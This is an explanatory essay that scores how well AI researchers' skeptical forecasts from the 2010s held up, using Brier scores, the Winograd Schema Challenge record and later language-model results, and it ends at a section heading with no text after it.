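# How well AI researchers' skeptical predictions of the 2010s held up

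## Who played down AI in the 2010s, what did they say, and how can it be scored?

Skeptical forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are claims that AI will do less, or do it later, than others expect. News outlets published many of them between about 2012 and 2018, and a good share came from practitioners, meaning people who build or research AI systems. AI had begun to improve quickly, and famous outsiders had begun to warn about where it might lead. Reporters asked practitioners whether the warnings were sound, and many of those quoted said no. By December 2026 enough had happened to check some of what they said, but many of their best-known remarks are hard to check because they include no date and no test.

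### The setting

The improvement came from deep learning, a method that trains many-layered networks of simple numerical units on data. With older techniques, experts had to program by hand how a computer should detect features such as the lines and corners in a picture. A deep learning system finds useful features for itself, and MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* gives this as the reason Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft all moved into the field within a few years. Two events of 2012 made the change visible. A University of Toronto network won ImageNet, the main image recognition contest, by a wide margin. A Google network running on 16,000 processors went through 10 million YouTube videos and began on its own to pick out cats, according to strategy+business' *An Advocate of Deep Learning*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of handwriting recognition who would become one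 of the best-known skeptics, was among the first to tell the public that something unusual was going on. He told the reporter John Markoff that a jump in accuracy of this kind was "very rare indeed" (the blog post *Deep learning part of artificial intelligence* (2012) reproduces the passage).

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom uses the title word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and the book examines the risks it may pose to human civilization. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for an academic journal in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Littman (2015) thought the superintelligence story was wrong but summarized it fairly in three steps. First, computers and software keep improving. Then someone creates a program as intelligent as a person, and the program improves itself so fast that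 an "intelligence explosion" follows. Finally, a single superintelligence outmaneuvers everybody else.

Better-known people soon took up the theme. Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and the physicist Stephen Hawking said it could be a big danger "in the not-too-distant future". The blog post *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reprinted a rebuttal that opens with both quotes. Musk also spoke of "summoning the demon", which Ford (2018) still cited four years later in *Architects of Intelligence*. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group that worries about advanced AI, released an open letter with many prominent signatures. That month Bill Gates wrote that he did not "understand why some people aren't concerned", which Sherman (2015) contrasted with the views of unworried experts in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*. Gates was milder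 than the coverage suggested. In an interview excerpted in *Bill Gates problem of strong AI with conflicting goals*, he agreed with Musk about the long-term danger but said he did not want to stop or slow the work.

The press turned to AI researchers to counter warnings about AI. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) used its headline to present the worried people as clever outsiders and the people who knew the machines as calm. That framing assumes that someone who builds a system can also foresee what its successors will do, an assumption few of the articles argued for.

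### The speakers

Two of the skeptics, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, had helped to make deep learning work. Ng started and led Google Brain, the project behind the cat network, in 2011 and 2012. He then co-founded the online course company Coursera and became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in May 2014, according to the interview *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu* (2016). LeCun invented the convolutional network, which engineers widely use to recognize images, video and speech. He became director of AI research at Facebook in late 2013 and stayed on part-time at New York University, according to the Simons Foundation's *Yann LeCun*. François Chollet, a skeptic at Google, also contributed to the field by writing Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and a textbook to go with it.

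Rodney Brooks built robots. He directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007, according to the biographical note to Brooks (2015), *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. His company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2014 he was chairman and chief technology officer of Rethink Robotics, whose robot Baxter learned repetitive tasks from the people working beside it. Michael Littman was a professor of computer science at Brown University and helped lead its robotics initiative.

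Oren Etzioni had been an AI researcher at the University of Washington for more than 20 years when he became chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, the institute was created partly to pursue the benefits of AI and partly to counter alarming messages about it. Etzioni therefore had an institutional reason to reassure people as well as a scientific one.

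Gary Marcus was mainly a critic. He held posts in psychology and neural science at New York University, and in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) he listed ten concerns about the method. The division between critics and builders was not strict, however. Marcus thanked Chollet for comments on the draft, and near the start he quoted Chollet's remark that, for the problems where deep learning had done best, the field had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017".

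None of these researchers played down everything about AI. Ng told an audience in 2016 that robots with AI would take people's jobs (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Etzioni expected that by 2035 driving in Seattle would be a hobby, like hunting. "Skeptical" is therefore a safer label for a claim than for a person, since a speaker could be too cautious about one thing and too hopeful about another in the same talk.

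### Four kinds of claim

These people made four kinds of statements: forecasts with a date, forecasts without one, claims that a method can never do something, and dismissals of a worry.

At a conference on the future of Seattle in about 2015, Etzioni said human-level intelligence is "not going to be here even in 20 years", as reported in Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*. This can be scored as a no-earlier-than forecast, a claim that something will not happen before a given year. Only the arrival of human-level AI before 2035 can prove it wrong, and it cannot be proved right until then.

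A prediction needs more than a date before it can be scored. In November 2014 Brooks wrote, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), that with spectacular luck the next 30 years would bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard". The deadline of 2044 is clear, but there is no agreed measure of a lizard's intentionality. Just before making this prediction, Brooks had pointed to a study of 95 earlier predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else, and concluded that people "just guess". His later predictions were much more exact. On January 1, 2018, he published a list with dates running to 2050, as he recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020).

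Undated forecasts are harder to score. In April 2017, a Wall Street Journal headline had LeCun saying that machines were "decades away" from matching the human brain. The word "decades" is the reporter's, so a scorer shouldn't take it to mean at least twenty years and hold LeCun to 2037. In the article itself, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017), LeCun's own phrase is "still quite far", which doesn't imply any particular year. Etzioni said in 2014 that much of what an average child finds easy would stay extremely difficult for AI "for many years to come", as quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). "Many years" could mean five or fifteen, so both Etzioni and his critics can choose a deadline after the fact.

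LeCun gave a reason for not predicting when machines would rival humans. He told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that such machines were "clearly a matter of time", but he compared research to driving in thick fog, where a new technique feels like an open highway until it turns out to be a parking lot with a brick wall at the end. Several earlier waves of AI had hit such a wall, he said, and deep learning might be next. He also doubted the "singularity", the idea of runaway machine progress, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential one. These are fair arguments for wide uncertainty, which includes the possibility that human-level AI is near. In the same interview, LeCun did put a date on a prediction about a more familiar subject, forecasting that many top universities would have data science departments within ten years.

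A claim that a method can never do something can be scored without a date, because a single counterexample refutes it. The clearest example is Chollet's May 2017 post on the Keras blog, *The limitations of deep learning*, which said that programming, scientific reasoning and long-term planning were out of reach of deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw at them". His reason was that a deep learning model is a chain of smooth geometric transformations, which turn one set of numbers into another. Such a chain works where the training examples lie close together, but he argued that most computer programs either have no practical equivalent of that form or have one that training will not find. In Chollet's view, even a developer with hundreds of thousands or millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code engineers had written for it, could not train a model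 to read a new description and write the program.

Chollet stated his test about as plainly as any skeptic did, but his hedging makes the claim hard to score. One sentence of his essay limits it to "current deep learning techniques", the next ones drop the word "current", and he went on to suggest that future systems might learn actual programs. Anyone scoring the claim has to decide whether a later system is a larger version of the old method or a new method. Marcus's claim is even harder to score. He wrote that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence, and a determined defender could count almost anything engineers add to a network as a supplement.

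A prediction of "never" can also rest on theory. Littman argued in his 2015 essay that the intelligence explosion "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science". He wrote that most problems we associate with human intelligence are NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast general solution to them, and that faster computers would therefore not help much. His argument is weaker than "demonstrably" implies. His own example, factoring large numbers, is not known to be NP-complete. He also explained that people get around hard problems by using rough mental models ("we cheat"), but gave no reason why a machine could not do this better. Chollet made the more careful claim that an intelligence explosion is implausible in a November 2017 essay listed on his personal site.

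Claims that something can never happen have the opposite weakness to Etzioni's 20 years, because no amount of waiting can confirm them. A skeptic whose claim about a method has held for a decade could still be proved wrong, but deserves more credit the harder people have tried to build what the skeptic said was impossible.

The remaining remarks are dismissals, which are often the most quotable and the least informative. Etzioni wrote in December 2014 that the popular fear of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He added that expecting AI to act for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. This argument about concepts may be a bad one, and later machines that act with little supervision bear on how good it was, but Etzioni did not name an event that would fail to happen by a given time. Littman was no more specific when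 he called fears of computers turning on people "simply not realistic". The warnings were often just as vague, such as the undated claim that AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

Skeptics also did not always address the argument they were dismissing. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made this complaint about Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on superhuman AI being close, so evidence that it was distant did not refute him. Etzioni partly agreed on another occasion, when he told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years. The remaining disagreement is about when to start thinking about it, which no later event can settle by itself.

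### Putting a number on a forecast

Forecasters who want others to check their work use three ideas that the press of the 2010s mostly did without.

*Resolution* means deciding, by stated criteria, whether a forecast event has happened. Problems in scoring forecasts usually begin at this step. "Human-level AI by 2035" could be judged by whether an AI can pass an exam, hold a job, or do every job, and those abilities might arrive many years apart. Brooks raised this problem in 2015, when he wrote that "intelligence" is what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called a suitcase word, one into which people pack many meanings, and that this makes it dangerous to answer questions about when machines will have it.

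*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten should occur. One event cannot show whether a person is well calibrated, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, turns probabilities and outcomes into a single number. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then average over all the forecasts:

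Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p the probability and o the outcome. Lower is better. Suppose that a researcher in 2015 gives a 10% chance that a machine will pass some test by 2025. If the machine passes, the forecast costs (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. If it does not, the cost is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01.

| Stated probability | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not |
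|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Because the score squares the gap, confident errors raise it sharply. Suppose the same researcher makes ten such forecasts, all at 10%. If one of the ten events happens, the average is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, a good score. If three happen, it is (3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would get the same score, even though the researcher was on the right side of seven questions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

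Practitioners rarely gave the public numbers of this sort, but Michael Littman did. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he put at 1% the chance that superhuman intelligence would follow within five years of a human-level AI running at human speed with a very fast internet connection. The forecast is precise, but it can be scored only if somebody builds the human-level system and people agree that they have. His squared error would then be 0.98 if superhuman intelligence followed within five years, and close to zero if it didn't.

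A Brier score is meaningful only if the speaker stated a probability. Everyone else made claims in plain words, which should be judged more coarsely as right, wrong, too early to tell, or impossible to tell. To give these claims a Brier score, the scorer would have to supply the missing probability, and the result would depend partly on that guess. For example, "never" could be read as 0%, which gives a full penalty point if the event occurs, or as 5%, on the view that people exaggerate in interviews.

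### Which quotations survive

Scoring also depends on which remarks people still remember. Nobody collected all the forecasts of the 2010s, and most have been forgotten. Predictions that turned out wrong make better stories than those that came true. For example, a researcher who said in 2015 that no machine would take over the world by 2020 was right, but people have little reason to repeat that prediction.

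Ng, for example, said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said this in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which dates from February 2015, when Siegel (2015) linked to it. The full passage is more guarded. Ng granted that an overcrowded Mars might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said that evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and added "I don't know". When the interviewer asked about sentient AI in 40 years, Ng talked about algorithms instead, and the interviewer noticed that he had not answered.

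Ng repeated the comparison for years and had shortened it by March 2017, when he said in a talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that worrying about killer robots was "a little bit like worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars". In *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), a blogger mocked the line and remarked on the difference that "only seven years of A.I. research makes". In the version quoted there, Ng still allows for killer robots "in the far future". The remark may well have been poor advice about what to work on, but as a forecast it gave no date, so seven years of research could not prove it wrong.

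Lists of experts were partisan from the start. In 2015 the writer Ramez Naam published *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* on Marginal Revolution. He noted that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, then quoted four people who were, Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng, all of them unworried. Naam did not explain how he had chosen them, and some of the quotations are weak evidence. In his, LeCun says only that most people who ask whether an AI could remove its own safeguards are not AI researchers or even computer scientists, which doesn't address whether it could.

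Scott Alexander, a blogger who took the risk seriously, answered in May with Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He accused Naam of repeating the same "cherry-picked" names as every other article and listed ten living researchers of his own, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The ten included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning. Alexander's list was no more a representative sample than Naam's, because his stated criteria required a researcher to be eminent and to have made "multiple strong statements" in favor of a near-term singularity or of extreme risk. The list therefore included the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humanity. Alexander thanked people from the Future of Life Institute and the Machine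 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two organizations that existed to promote concern about AI risk. Two days later the Future of Life Institute recommended the list to its readers in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015).

Alexander's post is most useful for the skeptics' longer statements, which he looked up. LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal skeptic, had also said that even if an AI uprising was "very unlikely and very far in the future", people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Alexander concluded that the two camps agreed on most things, including that human-level AI was not close, and differed mainly over when to start preparing. He had an interest in making the gap look small, because that made the worry about AI look respectable. But the LeCun quotation is real, and Naam's list omits it.

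The *Popular Science* article chose its researchers more fairly than either list did. Its author, Erik Sofge, said that he picked them for their work on machine learning, without regard to their published opinions, and printed their answers nearly whole. But even a fair choice of a handful of people cannot show what a field believes. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) explained that a reader of collected quotations does not know how many names there were to choose from, or what biases decided which ones reached print. Katja Grace's own survey instead asked 355 machine learning researchers, and Etzioni had run a small poll in 2016, which AI Impacts describes in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. A contributor to Econlib compared the dueling lists to the minimum wage debate, where economists can also fill a page with experts on either side. He wrote that when this happens, it is because the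 profession does not know enough to tell who is right.

Evidence of this quality calls for a strict rule. A prediction should be judged by its original wording where that survives, rather than by the headline or joke that grew out of it, and with the speaker's hedges included. A claim that has no test should be marked unscored, however foolish or wise it now sounds. The Mars comparison is therefore unscored, but another statement from the same interview can be scored. Asked about the next 40 years, Ng said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". As evidence, he said that translation programs had been given far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. The remark never became famous, but it is a claim about what the methods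 of 2015 could do, and it has been tested in the years since.

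## Were they right about language?

Ng pointed to translation to show how far AI had to go, and several other skeptics took their examples from language. This was fair, because programs of the mid-2010s could transcribe speech and produce rough translations, but nobody could hold a sensible conversation with one for long. Work on language then changed more than almost any other part of AI because of language models, deep learning systems that engineers train to predict text and that can then answer questions, write and code. Claims about language are easier to check than most because researchers had already built tests with right and wrong answers.

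### The trophy and the suitcase

The best known of these tests is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. It is named after the AI pioneer Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the first example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words, which change what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives Levesque's most famous pair. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The program gets one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and has to pick which of the two nouns the pronoun refers to. Guessing gives a score of 50%, while people score between 90 and 96% in most studies.

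The pairs seemed to require common sense because Levesque had designed them to defeat shortcuts. Both sentences in a pair have the same grammar, so grammar does not help, and a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" works for only one of them. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association gives away, such as one about a racecar that passed a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Solving the remaining pairs seemed to depend on knowledge of the world. One requires knowing that a thing does not fit into a container when the thing is too large or the container too small. Others depend on knowing that a pillar blocks the view, or that people ought to be grateful to whoever pays for their college education.

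In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described a conference panel where most of the well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered, naming Winograd schemas and a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The panelist who named the schemas said that recent results on them had been 50 to 60%, and that "in the next two years, we will not get 80, 90% on that", whatever techniques people used.

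Few skeptical forecasts of the decade are as easy to score as this one, which has a number and a deadline and leaves no room to argue about methods. The starting date is missing, but Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that the forecaster had one year left. The two years therefore ended in late 2018, or in early 2019 if Yudkowsky was rounding.

The "recent result" was probably the winning score of 58% in the only contest held on the challenge, in 2016. The contest's 60 pronoun problems came mostly from published stories and articles, and had no twin sentences to rule out tricks. On the standard set of 273 real schemas, the winning team's system scored 52.8%, barely better than guessing.

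Yudkowsky already thought the forecaster might be getting nervous, and linked to a paper reporting a score of up to 70%, apparently *Cause-Effect Knowledge Acquisition and Neural Association Model* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2017). But that score came from a modified set of questions. Kocijan and colleagues warn that such sets were usually picked by hand and that the results might not carry over to the full set. Liu and colleagues themselves wrote that there was "no shortcut" to solving the problem.

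A year later Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, found something close to one. They put each noun in the pronoun's place and let a language model judge which version of the sentence was more probable. Their better scoring rule looked only at the words after the pronoun:

score(noun) = P(words after the pronoun | words before it, with the noun in the pronoun's place)

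For the trophy sentence, the rule compares the probability of "is too large" after "because the trophy" and after "because the suitcase", then picks the noun that gives the higher probability. The models had learned only to predict words in books, news and web pages, and nobody had given them any facts about containers. An average over 14 of them scored 63.7% on the 273 schemas. To reach that score, Trinh and Le had trained some of the models on nearly a million web documents that shared phrases with the test questions, though not the answers.

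Trinh and Le also checked which words had most influenced the decision. In 97 of 133 cases, the word that distinguishes the two sentences of the pair was among the two most influential. They took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". In October 2018 Walid Saba replied in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* that methods based on data could not be serious models of such reasoning. The results at the time supported Saba, since 63.7% is much nearer to guessing than to human performance. The later scores, most of them from Kocijan and colleagues, are closer to human performance.

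| When | System | 273 Winograd schemas | 60 contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Winner of the 2016 contest | 52.8% | 58.3% |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's combined language models | 63.7% | 70.0% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | – |
| May 2019 | BERT with extra training | 72.5% | – |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa with extra training | 90.1% | 87.5% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 without extra training | 88.3% | – |

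The panelist was right. In late 2018 the record on the real schemas was 16 points below the lower of the two figures in the forecast, and GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, was 9 points short in February 2019. The best score on the easier contest problems was 70% by mid-2018. But in June 2019, roughly half a year after the deadline, a system reached 89% on a related collection of schemas. That November, researchers at the Allen Institute, which Etzioni ran, reached 90.1% on the standard set. The record had risen 11 points in the year or two up to June 2018, and it rose 26 more in the next 17 months. The same forecast with a three-year deadline would probably have been wrong.

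Another skeptic, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, foresaw how the challenge would end. In February 2011 he warned Davis by email that it would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and that somebody would beat it without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues now say he was right. Their opinion carries some weight because they include two of the challenge's creators and the graduate student who was first to score well above chance on it, but they also include Gary Marcus, who had a stake in the answer.

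Hofstadter was right that brute force would succeed, but he expected engineers to find tricks for one "very narrow" kind of puzzle, and the method that worked was general. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, scored 88.3% on Winograd schemas without being given any example schemas, and it could also translate, summarize and answer questions.

### Marcus's concerns about language

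Six of the ten concerns in Marcus's 2018 paper on deep learning bear on language. Most of the headings include the words "thus far", so they describe the systems of 2018 rather than make forecasts. Those descriptions were largely accurate. The forecasts are in the surrounding text, where Marcus explains which limits he expected to last.

The first concern is that deep learning needs too much data. Marcus coined the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this definition once can immediately say whether they have a schmister. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition in words, but it had one within about two years. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words, and it used the words properly in sentences. Marcus was right that training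 needs a lot of data, and it now takes more than ever. Kocijan and colleagues mention models trained on half a trillion words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take a person about 11,000 years.

Marcus also thought that what the networks learned was shallow. His evidence was an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on 16 systems that answered questions about a passage of text. When Jia and Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage, such as one about an invented quarterback in an invented championship, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. This was a fair measurement of the systems of 2017, and it explains why Marcus was less impressed by good test scores than the press was.

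Marcus also raised concerns about sentence structure and inference. Sentences can have clauses inside clauses, but most networks of the time handled a sentence as a string of words. Marcus called their substitutes for real structure "ultimately inadequate". He argued that a system that cannot tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" cannot work out who is leaving whom. The word "ultimately" makes his claim about structure a forecast, and that forecast has held up badly. Language models still take in text as a sequence, yet they write long computer programs, in which one misplaced bracket can break the whole program.

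Marcus was most definite about common sense. He listed questions that anyone can answer without special training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He wrote that such problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for", and that as far as he knew nobody had tried to use it on them. Trinh and Le posted their results about five months later. By the end of 2019, a deep learning system scored close to humans on a test of common sense written largely by Marcus's frequent co-author.

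A less noticed passage has held up even worse. Marcus discussed a proposal by LeCun and others to train networks without human labels by having them predict the next frame of a video. He thought the approach useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Language models are trained the same way, except that they predict the next word. Marcus, a leading skeptic, had considered the idea that would transform the field and judged that it would not help with the problems he cared about. LeCun, who was skeptical about much else, had thought it promising.

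Marcus's remaining concern was that the answers of deep learning systems "often cannot be fully trusted". This was true in 2018, and recent measurements show that it is still true of many systems. Overall, Marcus was good at identifying the faults of existing systems but poor at predicting which of them would need "entirely different sorts of tools" to fix.

### Chollet on diminishing returns, Hofstadter on translation

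Chollet's December 2017 remark about "diminishing returns", which Marcus quoted at the head of his paper, covered only the previous two years and problems where the big gains had already come, namely vision and speech. It was about right for the ImageNet contest. The winner's error rate fell from roughly 16% in 2012 to under 4% in 2015 and a little over 2% in 2017, which left little to gain.

Chollet's remark was right on its own terms, but Marcus was wrong to infer from it the larger claim that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". Slower gains on nearly solved problems are weak evidence about problems the method has barely touched, and at the end of 2017 the biggest of these was language.

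A few weeks later, Hofstadter published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) in The Atlantic. He gave the program passages in several languages and compared its output with what a careful translator would write. One English passage described a couple who own everything in pairs, such as his car and her car. In French, the word for "his" or "her" depends on the thing owned, not the owner, so Google's translation used the same words for both cars and lost the point of the passage. Hofstadter concluded that the program processed words with no idea of what they stood for. He thought machines with real understanding were possible but very far away.

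Hofstadter's criticism of the program was correct. His forecast had no date, so under a strict rule it stays unscored. In a 2023 interview, he said that the new language models had upset beliefs he had held for most of his life, and that he now feared AI would soon leave humanity behind. He could have been wrong both times, so his change of mind doesn't settle whether the forecast was wrong, but it does show that by "far away" in 2018 he meant much longer than five years.

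### Brooks and the agent that remembers

The one item about conversation in Brooks's dated list of January 1, 2018 is an agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. He expected a short gap between the two because people already had the hardware at home, in speakers like Amazon's Echo.

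After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Brooks gave himself half a point in his January 2024 review. People could now talk to the program aloud, and it did not fall into obvious patterns, but the only memory it could update was the text of the current conversation. Two years later he marked himself down further. "I was too optimistic", he wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, because an agent that follows the flow of human life would need some form of memory for past episodes, and probably a model that keeps learning. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his August 2026 tidying of the list, left the item and its dates unchanged.

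A more generous judge could give Brooks full credit. In April 2025, the year he had named, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, which is long-term context in an ordinary sense. The underlying network does not change, because separate software stores the old conversations and adds relevant parts of them to the model's input. Brooks did not specify whether that would count. Either way, it was one of the most accurate predictions any skeptic made about language, and Brooks notes with some irony that many readers had thought his list very pessimistic.

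Brooks grades another of his predictions more generously. In 2018 he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers about it already existed. He now counts this as a success, because language models took over in 2023 and the paper behind them, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. His timing was excellent, but language models are a much larger use of deep learning rather than a successor to it. Brooks admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

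### Language in 2026

By 2026, ordinary language use was no longer a weak point for AI. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. To do that, a program has to follow what the other person says and answer their actual objections.

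Inference has improved just as much. Marcus wrote in 2018 that no deep learning system could draw open-ended inferences from real-world knowledge with "anything like human-level accuracy". In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to a day. It got 49 right. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

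Models are less reliable about plain facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a quiz on which a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model either got wrong or declined. The firm put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). A model with this rate that got 700 of 1,000 questions right would answer about 177 of the other 300 wrongly and decline the remaining 123.

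The rate varies widely between models. The firm's October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can get a low rate by often declining to answer, so a low rate does not mean that it knows more. But all three are deep learning systems, so the spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model and what they reward. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that guessing is built into the method, although Marcus was right to warn that it would be a lasting problem.

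### "Fluent output is not understanding"

Skeptics answer, first, that the machines produce good language without understanding it. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (March 2024), Marcus went line by line through an essay he had written in 2022 and marked nearly everything "still true" or "pending". He had written in that essay that we are a long way from machines that "genuinely understand human language", and that predicting the words in a sentence is not the deep comprehension that true AI would need. He granted in 2024 that scaling, which means making models better with more data, computation and parameters, had "undeniably helped", but denied that it had solved any of the problems he had listed.

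Kocijan and colleagues make the same case with more evidence. They report that Elazar and colleagues had found three reasons to distrust the high Winograd scores: the scoring was lax, some schemas contained accidental clues, and models had picked up relevant material in training. Correcting for all three lowered the scores significantly. About one schema in seven could be solved from simple word associations, which Levesque's rules were supposed to prevent. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for the choice. Kocijan and colleagues think the mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to work out a pronoun, a machine must do so too.

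The second part of the reply is that today's systems differ from the ones the skeptics criticized. Developers have added tools such as search engines and calculators, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. Marcus points to retrieval-augmented generation, where a program looks up documents and passes the relevant passages to the language model. He regards this as a symbolic technique of the kind he had urged the field to adopt. In 2018 he had recommended combining neural networks for perception with symbolic systems for inference and abstraction.

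Several of these claims can be tested. If a model succeeds only because it saw the test in training, it should do much worse on questions it cannot have seen. Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3 for this and found 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas in its training text, in a different format, but its score was only 2.6% lower on the questions with no sign of overlap. Unpublished physics problems are a stricter test, and the best models now pass it. If the skill is limited to one practiced task, it should disappear in a model that has not practiced that task, and GPT-3 had no such practice. Elazar and colleagues were criticizing models with extra training on schemas, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the criticism does not cover models like GPT-3.

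The claim about additions can also be tested by removing them. Neither GPT-3 nor Trinh and Le's models had a search engine or other tools, so language models beat the Winograd schemas without symbolic help. Marcus has a better argument about current products, because calculators and databases are symbolic systems, and a model that uses one is closer to the hybrid he asked for than to the bare network of 2018. Reinforcement learning, however, should not count as an addition. Marcus cited DeepMind's Atari players, which were trained by deep reinforcement learning, as an example of how shallow deep learning was, so he was already treating the technique as part of deep learning when he criticized its failures.

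No test can show whether a system that passes every such check "genuinely" understands. Marcus does not name a result that would change his mind, and by saying "genuinely" he can discount any result in advance. The claim may still be true, and philosophers have good reasons to care about it, since a high score doesn't settle what, if anything, is going on inside the machine. But the claim doesn't predict what the machine will do, so it cannot be used to defend a forecast about the machine's behavior. The argument of Kocijan and colleagues can also be used against the skeptics. If a machine can resolve pronouns without the human method, then lacking that method is no reason to expect it to fail at the next task.

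The verdict on Ng's 2015 claim that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas" also depends on how those words are defined. Today's models use the transformer, a network design from 2017, so anyone who considers it a new idea can say that Ng was right. But the first real progress on the Winograd schemas did not need it. Trinh and Le used recurrent networks, a type known since the 1990s, and a transformer they tried for comparison did no better. Ng's observation about data has held up, since machines still need far more text than any person could read. He took this as a sign that the methods of the day would not be enough, but for language, more text and larger networks of the same general kind went much further than he expected.

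## Were they right that AI would not act on its own?

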